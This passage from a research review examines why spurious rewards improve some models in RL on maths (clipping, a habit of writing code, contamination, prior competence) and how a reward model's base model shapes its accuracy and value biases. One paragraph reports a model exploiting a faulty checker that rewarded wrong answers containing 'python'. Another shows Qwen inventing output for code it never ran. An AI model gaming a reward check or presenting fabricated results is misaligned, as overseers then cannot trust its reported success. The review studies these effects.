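Clipping pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities, but it affects common and rare tokens differently. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the downward pull would start only above 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token can rise freely, but if it falls below 0.68, clipping pulls it back up. A token with a probability of 0.02 is pulled down as soon as it passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many updates, this difference makes the model's common choices more common.

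They tested the idea by switching clipping off, and also by making only one update per batch, which kept the ratio at 1. With clipping, random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points and increased the average probability of the tokens the model chose. Without clipping, that probability stayed roughly constant and accuracy did not improve reliably. Results varied widely with the random seed, though, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

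Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result. When they trained the same model on the same problems with random rewards, it often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping was too weak for the model to learn anything from it.

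That calculation is weaker evidence than their unclipped runs, which show that clipping is not necessary for a gain. The calculation compares the sizes of the two effects, but under random rewards the ordinary updates point in random directions and largely cancel over time, while a small pull in a consistent direction adds up.

In the runs by Chen and colleagues, the model's answers became more predictable with clipping and more varied without it, but accuracy could rise in either case. PPO uses the same kind of clipping, so any bias from clipping could also arise in RLHF. DPO has no such clipping rule, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

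### The habit of writing code

Making a model's common behaviour more common helps only if that behaviour leads to correct answers. Shao and colleagues found a likely example in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often writes Python while solving maths problems, even though it can't run the code. For example, when asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, made up the output "10.816653826391969", and correctly answered 3√13.

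The table shows how often four models wrote code on MATH-500 before training, and how accurate they were with and without it.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code, the paper's table gives 35.0% and its text 28.0%. Only 28.0% fits the model's overall score of 49.4%.)

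Of the four models that wrote code, the two maths models gave better answers when they used it, and the other two gave worse ones. The Llama models, OLMo2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't write code. Training that strengthened each model's existing habits would therefore help the maths models most.

The share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code rose from 65% to around 90% or more under every spurious reward. The rise came within about 15 steps with format and incorrect rewards. It was slower with random rewards, but the share eventually reached 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of its gain. Correct rewards also increased the use of code at first, but it later declined as the model got better at reasoning in words.

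To check whether code caused the improvement, the researchers made the models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.6% to 22.2% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. They then trained models with a reward for any answer containing the word "python", and again only the maths models improved much.

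But code can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers withheld the reward from answers that contained Python, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect reward still produced as large a gain on MATH-500 as before, and it still helped on AMC and AIME problems, but less than before. Training may also have strengthened other good habits in the model, such as avoiding repetition. For OLMo2-7B-SFT, which did worse when it used code, the same restriction turned losses into gains of 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the incorrect one.

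Incorrect rewards may also carry useful information. A wrong answer can be close to the right one, so some of the rewarded reasoning is sound. To earn the reward, the model must also finish its solution and present an answer that the checker can read. Some "wrong" labels may even be right. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the labels Zhu and colleagues built from a model's wrong answers turned out to be correct.

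### Did the models already know the test problems?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute these gains to contamination. They suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems and their solutions in pretraining, and that spurious rewards made it recall the answers more often.

Researchers gave each model the first part of a problem and checked whether it could write the rest word for word. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed a MATH-500 question about powers of 2 and then answered it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question. The table shows how often each model completed a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

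| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Its training data clearly included many of these problems. This fits the AIME results, where spurious rewards helped much more on the 2024 problems than on the 2025 ones.

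Wu and colleagues avoided contamination by writing a program that generates new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with several rewards. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding every wrong answer damaged the model's ability quickly. They concluded that the earlier gains came from contamination rather than mathematical strength.

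The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Qwen may have been good at competition maths but not at this task, because long calculations with exact decimal answers require different skills, and its accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. Rewarding every wrong answer is also a harsher test than the incorrect reward in *Spurious Rewards*, which is given for one plausible wrong answer per problem.

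Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. When given partial problems, the newer Qwen3-8B showed the same contamination pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not. They then trained models with incorrect rewards and measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model. On MATH-500, the answers became more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the full text, including the problem, became less predictable. Both became less predictable to Llama and OLMo.

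The researchers also copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, to see which layers were responsible for the improvement. The results pointed to layers 18 to 20, particularly the parts that other researchers have linked to stored facts. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons there raised or lowered performance on contaminated tests.

This is good evidence that these layers contribute to the gains, but weaker evidence that the gains come from memory. For these internal tests, Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include any question the model had learned to solve. They also treated MinervaMath as contaminated because its scores changed sharply, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of its 272 problems in the study by Wu and colleagues.

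Other results are hard to explain by recall alone. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which would make a memorised answer wrong. But it stopped using code when they rewrote the problems as different stories, so familiar wording still affected how it solved them.

### What the model can already solve

*Mirage or Method?* tests whether spurious rewards can work without contamination, and argues that this depends on the model's prior competence, measured by pass@k. A model with a high pass@k can find the right answer but may not give it every time, so even training on a spurious reward might make it more consistent.

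One study trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on logic puzzles and tested them on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on stored knowledge. Both models had a high pass@k on the test's Operation problems and a low pass@k on its Logic problems. When given part of the text of an Operation problem, neither model could complete the rest.

| Reward | Qwen, Operation | Llama, Operation | Qwen, Logic | Llama, Logic |
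|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 28.8 |
| Correct | 82.4 | 76.0 | 46.4 | 34.4 |
| Random | 53.6 | 69.2 | 6.8 | 23.6 |
| Incorrect | 60.8 | 70.0 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| Format | 37.2 | 68.8 | 6.8 | 28.0 |

Random rewards raised both models' scores on Operation and lowered them on Logic. The effect therefore isn't limited to Qwen or to maths, and it doesn't require a model to have memorised the test word for word. The models could still have seen similar problems in pretraining, which a completion test would miss.

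The evidence of improvement is much stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Judging from the scores, Operation seems to have about 250 questions. If so, Qwen's gain of 26.4 points is about six times its standard error, while Llama's gain of 8.8 points is only about twice its standard error. Llama also gained nearly the same amount from each of the three spurious rewards. It may simply have learned to present its answers better, which could happen with any of the three.

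A high pass@k didn't guarantee a benefit. Both models also had a high pass@k on KOR-Bench's Counterfactual problems, but incorrect rewards lowered Qwen's score by 4.4 points and Llama's by 3.2. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 13.6 points and Llama's by only 0.8, though Llama had little room to improve because it started at 86.4%.

Correct rewards gave the highest score in 21 of the study's 22 combinations of model and test and tied for first in the other, but the advantage was sometimes tiny. Qwen scored 71.0% on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 70.8% with entropy minimisation, which trains a model to be more confident in its own answers and needs no correct ones. Llama scored 38.6% with correct rewards and 38.3% with entropy minimisation. The Llama result doesn't fit the competence explanation well, because the researchers had classed maths as one of Llama's weak subjects.

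Correct rewards made a large difference on less familiar tasks. On a set of logic puzzles, Qwen rose from 1.5% to 42.6% with correct rewards, but reached no more than 10.2% with any other signal.

### Stronger models and lucky rewards

Chen and colleagues also think prior ability matters, but they focus on how often the model is already right. They gave random rewards to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. It also improved with clipping. This is strong evidence against the idea that only Qwen models can benefit. It doesn't rule out contamination, because the researchers say both the original Llama model and the stronger model show signs of it on MATH-500.

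The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no clear progress when trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions instead of the usual ones, but the distilled Llama model and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from the Qwen team, improved. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed to make similar gains even on the easier problems. In *Spurious Rewards*, however, it improved with random rewards after about 100 steps.

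To explain why stronger models benefit, Chen and colleagues calculated how much random rewards interfere with learning. If *n* of the *G* answers in a group are correct, then correct rewards favour those answers by a total of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. On average, random rewards reduce this total by exactly the same amount, leaving nothing. The variance of the loss is a quarter of this expression. In a group of 16, it is therefore 1.0 when 8 answers are correct, 0.75 when 12 are, and 0.23 when 15 are.

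This helps explain why training is steadier for a model that is nearly always right. It doesn't explain why the model improves, because the average push towards correct answers is zero however strong the model is. The expression is the same for 4 correct answers out of 16 as for 12, so by this measure a model that is usually wrong would train as steadily as one that is usually right. The paper adds that, in stronger models, more of the damage comes from failing to reward correct answers than from rewarding wrong ones, but this doesn't change the average push.

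### Identical answers, different results

In most of these experiments, each model learns from its own answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the answers from that of the model. They took one OLMo-2-7B checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to newly generated maths word problems. They gave the answers random rewards, then trained both checkpoints on both sets, keeping each answer's reward the same for both.

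| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Best of 16 runs | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets. Mao and colleagues conclude that answer quality can't fully explain why some models benefit from random rewards, and that the state of the model being trained also matters.

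The evidence that the later checkpoint gains more than the earlier one is much stronger on the later checkpoint's answers. On the earlier checkpoint's answers, one run that gained 66.5 points accounts for nearly all of the later checkpoint's average gain. The later checkpoint's other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. On the later checkpoint's answers, even excluding the best run of each, the later checkpoint gained about 11.7 points on average and the earlier one about 2.3.

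In another experiment, the researchers replaced each maths problem with random tokens and trained a checkpoint from later in mid-training, again with random rewards. Its accuracy on real problems started at 20.5%. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5% when the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, but accuracy never went above 23% when the whole prompt was random. The instruction alone seems to have been enough to make the model practise answering in a useful way. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

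These best runs show what training can do, but their results are better than a developer could expect. Random rewards had different effects in different runs, and identifying the best run requires a test with known answers.

The researchers also ran RL on checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-2-7B's development. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones had little effect. Once mid-training began, random rewards could also produce large gains. A checkpoint's accuracy before RL was a poor predictor of how much it would improve. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, though pass@k might have distinguished them beforehand.

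### Which training methods worked on other models?

Several papers claim that models can learn from very little information, and researchers developed many of these methods on Qwen. Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used one from the Qwen family. Later tests on other models and tasks had mixed results.

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on test problems without their answers. The model answers each problem many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the majority answer. Gupta and Joshi report that the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME. At the start, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Even when the majority answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it, so they correctly earned nothing.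 When Shao and colleagues tried the method on their ten models, the Qwen models improved about as much as they did with correct rewards, but few of the others improved.

The benefit of training on a single example also varied by model. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on one well-chosen problem could match training on a full dataset. Shao and colleagues found that it added 26.0 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score but usually failed to help Llama and OLMo. Their test may have understated the method's benefit, because they used the same problem for every model and left out a term that the original recipe used to keep answers varied. The Qwen2.5-7B they trained scored 54.8%, while the one Wang and colleagues trained scored 71.2% under the same evaluation. *Mirage or Method?* found that training on one example generally helped with the type of task it came from, but was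 not enough to improve performance more widely on unfamiliar tasks.

Negative-only training penalises wrong answers but doesn't reward correct ones. In *Mirage or Method?*, it helped keep the models' answers varied, but improved accuracy mainly on tasks they were already good at. Ordinary training with correct rewards also worked on the unfamiliar tasks. This suggests that these shortcuts can bring out an ability a model already has, but are poor substitutes for accurate rewards when it needs to learn something new.

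### Partly wrong rewards

Human preference labels contain mistakes but are rarely pure noise, so experiments with partly wrong rewards are a closer match for RLHF. In one such experiment, described by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on some of the training questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the formula for J predicts only slower learning. Qwen's recorded starting score was 4.8%, compared with about 41% in the other studies, so much of its improvement may have come from learning the answer format. Even so, the same amount of noise can have little effect on one starting model and make training fail for another.

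A reward model's mistakes can also follow a pattern, which makes them easier for the model being trained to exploit. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, also covered in the review, a faulty checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. *Spurious Rewards* rewarded the same word and improved Qwen2.5-Math, because that model usually got the answer right when it wrote Python.

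## Does it matter which base model the reward model is built on?

Yes, two reward models trained on the same preference data can differ in accuracy, in the words they score highly, and in how well they work for tuning a given model. More preference data shrinks some of these differences. However, the clearest evidence of an effect on the tuned model comes from reward models that share a base model and differ only in their later training.

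### From language model to reward model

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal representation of a text into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. The new layer starts with no information about preferences, but the rest of the network keeps what it learned in pretraining and any later tuning.

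Developers then train the model on pairs of answers, with a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model that DPO also uses. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *y_w* is the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one. If both answers get the same score, the reward model is predicting a 50% chance that people prefer *y_w*, and the loss is 0.69. If *y_w* scores 2 points higher, the prediction rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

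The reward model's training loss only constrains the difference in score between answers that are compared in the training data. Many scoring functions can fit those comparisons equally well but score other answers differently. How a reward model scores an unfamiliar answer therefore depends partly on what the base model learned before preference training.

Pretraining thus affects RLHF through both the model being trained and the reward model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a starting model is twice as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love" to some question, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. If the reward model scores "Freedom" 0.1 higher than "Love", the optimal tuned model is 5.4 times as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love". If the reward model scores "Love" 0.1 higher, the ratio falls to 0.74, and "Love" becomes the more likely answer.

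### Forty models, one dataset

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) reports the broadest comparison. The researchers took 40 released chat models (0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters), which they call "base models", and trained each as a reward model on the same small preference dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference. They tried ten learning rates for each model and kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out preference pairs, so a poor learning rate is unlikely to explain the results.

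The researchers tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Its score averages accuracy over four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. More than half of the top 30 reward models on its leaderboard in December 2024 were built on Llama 3.x models, so the researchers treated Llama as the default choice. In each of three size groups, the best alternative beat the Llama model by 3% to 14%. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were consistently better than Llama. The researchers also trained reward models to predict ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and again found better choices than Llama.

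These gains are relative, so for a reward model that scores 70, they would amount to between 2 and 10 points. They also compare the best of many candidates with one default, and the best of many usually scores higher partly by luck. The choice of test pairs alone gives each score a standard error of a little under a point, so the smallest gains may be partly chance, but a 14% gain is much too large for chance to explain.

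Training 40 reward models took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a less compute-intensive way to choose a base model. They compared the reward models' RewardBench scores with the chat models' results on 33 common benchmarks. Several benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with RewardBench, and the most consistent was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. But the benchmarks were poor at identifying the best models. A correlation across models from 0.5B to 10B can be high because large models do better than small ones on most tasks, which does not help a developer choose between two 7B models.

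A regression combined five predictors: two coding benchmarks, a safety benchmark, an instruction-following benchmark and the number of parameters. Its picks for the top 5 to 10 models overlapped with the true list 18% more, on average, than the best single benchmark's picks did. But the researchers fitted the final regression to all 40 models and apparently judged its picks on the same 40, so it may do worse on new ones.

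They also estimated what data each model was pretrained on, using the average probability it assigned to text from GitHub, books, arXiv, Wikipedia and StackExchange. Adding these estimates to the regression cut its average error from 3.2% to 1.7%. This suggests that pretraining data may matter, but the estimates may also reflect the model's general quality, because a better language model assigns higher probabilities to most text, whether or not it was trained on that text.

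### Which version of a model to start from

The starting model's family and post-training both matter. Ahrabian and colleagues built reward models from Llama 3.1 8B and several models trained from it, including all three stages of Tülu 3. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did the same with much more preference data and a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most domains, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four.

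| Reward model's starting model | RewardBench (Ahrabian and colleagues) | RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after RLVR | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

In both studies, the base model made the worst reward model. Starting from the SFT version raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs from 64.7% to 84.9% and on its difficult chat pairs from 53.7% to 70.8%. Accuracy on ordinary chat barely changed, because the base model already got 93.9% of those pairs right.

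Results for the later stages conflict. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO and RLVR lowered the score by 3% and 5% relative to SFT. Reasoning fell most, from 85.8% after SFT to 78.5% after RLVR. That fall is odd because the RLVR stage trains mathematics, though 69% of the reasoning pairs test code. Malik and colleagues found no fall in the average. Safety dropped from 89.8 to 86.0 after DPO, but gains in factual accuracy and maths made up for it.

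The amount of preference data may explain the disagreement. Malik and colleagues combined about 270,000 preference pairs from Tülu 3 with 80,000 from Skywork. When they used either set alone, the reward models built on the DPO and RLVR stages scored 0.7 to 1.5 points below the one built on the SFT stage. The gap disappeared when they used both. However, they did most of their hyperparameter search on the SFT version and report the best run for each model, which gives that version a slight advantage, so differences of a point are weak evidence either way.

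The best starting model can also change with the data. In the same experiments, reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct by about 6 points with either dataset alone, but Qwen led by 0.5 points with the two combined. This reversal comes from one small domain of 102 prompts that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The combined data raised Qwen's score there to 87.6, from 62.4 with the Tülu pairs alone. Averaged over the other five domains, Llama led by 72.1 to 70.4. Qwen was better at maths with every dataset, and its 7B reward model beat one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in that domain by 71.6 to 69.9. Qwen's chat models are also strong at maths, so the reward model seems to have inherited that strength.

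### Freedom and love

Accuracy tests measure how often a reward model is right, but they reveal little about what it favours when there is no right answer. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they had scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a possible answer. A reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one that the same developer built on Llama with the same preference data gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

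To measure this more systematically, they used a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of words about *agency* (individual goals, as in "success" and "ability") and *communion* (relationships, as in "family" and "friendship"). They took ten leading reward models from RewardBench, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, and recorded how each ranked these words as answers to 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

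When the question was about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a reward model that just gave high scores to certain words would rank them highly for both kinds of question. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

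The Llama reward models favored agency only in comparison with the Gemma models. On average, the Llama models' ten highest-scoring words included more words about communion (3.7) than about agency (2.3). The Gemma models' top ten included five words about communion and none about agency.

The results for five moral categories were less consistent. Like communion words, words about care ranked higher with Gemma when the question asked for the best thing and higher with Llama when it asked for the worst. But for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the differences between Gemma and Llama were in the same direction for both kinds of question. These differences may reflect how the reward models respond to the words themselves, whatever the question.

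### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If reward models inherit this difference, it should already exist in the language models they come from. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary. The chat versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, and so did the base versions, which had no instruction or preference tuning.

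They then searched the whole shared vocabulary without choosing words in advance. By the formula that underlies DPO, the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts like a reward that would turn one model into the other. Used directly, this ratio picks out junk tokens that neither model would ever write, because tiny probabilities can differ by enormous factors. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

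$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

Here *p* is a token's probability under Gemma and *q* its probability under Llama. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten.

Of the roughly 85,500 tokens scored for the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 chat models with seven Llama 3 chat models, from 1B to 70B parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

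This is good evidence that the difference existed before reward training, but weaker evidence about its cause. With only two families, any other difference between Llama and Gemma would correlate with the result just as well. In the group of ten, for example, three of the four Gemma reward models had 27 billion parameters, while all the Llama ones had 3 to 8 billion.

### How much preference data it takes

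Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and hyperparameters. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start of training. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, it narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same.

More data helped. The researchers tried between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback, and concluded that it took about 100,000 to mitigate the difference. That figure does not hold for every base model. When they added Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, its reward model favoured communion even more than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between Qwen and the other two. The gap seemed to widen during the Skywork run.

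Christian and colleagues also examined two reward models by other developers that still differed strongly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Those developers had deliberately preserved the models' ability to generate text, which may have preserved the bias too. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with LoRA, and updating all the weights instead might remove the inherited difference with less data.

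The experiments measured reward scores but did not tune a language model, so nobody yet knows how much of the difference would reach a chatbot's answers. The main tests also scored single-word answers to prompts people rarely give a chatbot, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues report that their earlier work found similar patterns in longer answers.

### When different models learn the same bias

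Another study seems to support the opposite conclusion. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, tested whether a short statement of identity would change a reward model's judgement of an answer. They put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise identical answers, and did the same with "black", "white" and "hispanic".

One study trained reward models from seven language models, with 350 million to 13 billion parameters, on preferences taken from Reddit votes. On legal questions, the Llama 2 7B reward model scored an answer higher with "I am a woman." than without it 98.8% of the time. Putting the phrase in front of the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points.

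Before reward training, the language models had different biases when asked directly which answer was better. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models generally favoured the same groups, with "woman" above "man" and "black" above the other racial groups, though the pattern for race was less consistent.

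The direction of the bias depended on the dataset. Reward models trained on Anthropic's preference data, whose answers came from language models, favoured answers with no statement of identity. Kumar and colleagues concluded that most of the bias came from the preference data. They reduced it by adding copies of the training pairs with randomly chosen prefixes, which made the reward model's accuracy much less sensitive to prefixes.

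The choice of base model affected the size of the reward model's bias more than its direction. On the legal questions, the gender prefixes shifted accuracy by an average of 13.9 points for GPT-J 6B but only 5.3 for Llama 2 7B, although both were about 79% accurate without prefixes.

The before-and-after comparison may also exaggerate how much agreement increased. The "before" results came from asking models to name the better answer, and some of those models had no training in following instructions, so their biases on that task may have been partly noise.

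### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies by Kumar and colleagues and by Christian and colleagues probably don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The first examined which way a bias points after training, and the second examined whether a difference between reward models remains. Reward models can all favour the same group and still differ in how strongly they do so. Both studies also found that preference training brought most of the models closer together.

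The prefix biases may well have converged more fully because the Reddit data contained a strong, if unintended, signal about how personal an answer should sound. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since each Reddit dataset had only around 10,000 examples, fewer than the smallest set in the word experiments. Ordinary preference data may contain little that bears on whether "Freedom" is a better answer than "Love", in which case the Bradley–Terry loss would leave that ranking largely dependent on what the network had already learned. Nobody has tested this directly. Researchers could run the word-ranking test on the prefix study's reward models, or add pairs about agency and communion to the training data and see how many it takes to close the gap.

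*PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning, provides further evidence that shared data makes reward models agree. It examines five small reward models built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, all trained on the same preferences as a larger one built on Llama 3.1 8B. The best weighted combination of the five explained 87% of the variation in the larger model's scores for answers to the same prompt. Nine reward models from other groups explained only 55%. But some of those nine were much less accurate, which may account for part of the gap.

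Even with shared data, the five small reward models scored between 61 and 76 on RewardBench 2, though they also differed in size. Two 8B models from the same series allow a closer comparison. Malik and colleagues report a score of 84.1 for the one built on Llama 3.1 and 78.4 for the one built on Qwen3.

### Should the reward model and the tuned model be related?

Reward models rank text from the family of language models they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight models and compared how reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen ranked them. Each group ranked answers from its own family higher than the other groups did. The difference was statistically significant, and the pattern held when the researchers separated the reward models by preference data. Every group ranked the same answers, so better writing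 by one family can't explain the pattern.

A related reward model might therefore score the answers of the model it is training too highly. In the one direct test, though, a related reward model gave better results. Malik and colleagues ran PPO from Tülu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. They also tested each reward model with best-of-16 sampling on answers from the same SFT model. The table leaves out three reward models that they deliberately trained on reversed preferences.

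| Reward model's starting model | Preference data | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT or final version) | Tülu, or Tülu and Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu, or Tülu and Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

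The PPO column is an average over nine tasks, on which the SFT model scored 54.1 before PPO. Best-of-16 used a different set of tasks, so the last two columns are not comparable. The Llama-based reward models were the most accurate and the best at choosing among finished answers, but they were the worst for PPO. Training with them added at most 2.3 points, while training with the nine Tülu-based ones in the first row added at least 5.4.

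Differences in preference data don't explain the gap. When both kinds of reward model were trained on the Tülu pairs with the same settings, PPO scored 59.5 and 60.3 with the two Tülu-based models and 56.4 with the Llama-based model. When they were trained on both datasets, it scored 60.4 with the Tülu-based model and 54.5 and 55.8 with the two Llama-based models.

The cause is unclear. The best-of-16 results show that the Llama-based reward models scored the SFT model's ordinary answers reliably. PPO moves the model towards answers it rarely wrote before, and the scores may have been less reliable on those. The spread of scores could also matter, as it did in the work on what makes a reward model a good teacher. At the same β, a reward model with more widely spread scores pushes the model further from its starting point. Malik and colleagues lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325 and still found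 the gap, but a lower β lets the model move even further. Raising β would better test whether training had gone too far.

The researchers advise developers to build the reward model from the same lineage as the model they are tuning. The evidence for this as a general rule is thin, because it comes from tuning one model with three reward models from outside its lineage. Even those were not very distant from it, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct have the same base model. The researchers used only reward models with the same tokenizer as Tülu, which excluded Qwen and Gemma. They also did not tune Llama Instruct with both Tülu-based and Llama Instruct-based reward models, which would show whether lineage matters or whether the Llama Instruct-based ones work badly with PPO in general.

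In the same experiments, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 performance across 113 reward models, so a more accurate reward model is clearly useful for picking answers. But the nine reward models in the first row differed by 19 points on RewardBench 2 and gave almost the same result after PPO. A developer who gained 10 points of accuracy by switching the reward model's base from Llama to Gemma might therefore see no improvement in the tuned model.

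### Keeping the reward model fixed

Researchers who compare starting models often use one reward model for all of them. This keeps the scoring rule the same, but the rule may suit some models better than others. If a Llama-based reward model is used to train both a Llama and a Qwen model, any difference in their gains reflects both the starting model and how well it matches the reward model. In the PPO experiments, changing the reward model for the same starting model moved the final score by up to 6 points, which is as large as many of the differences between starting models reported earlier.

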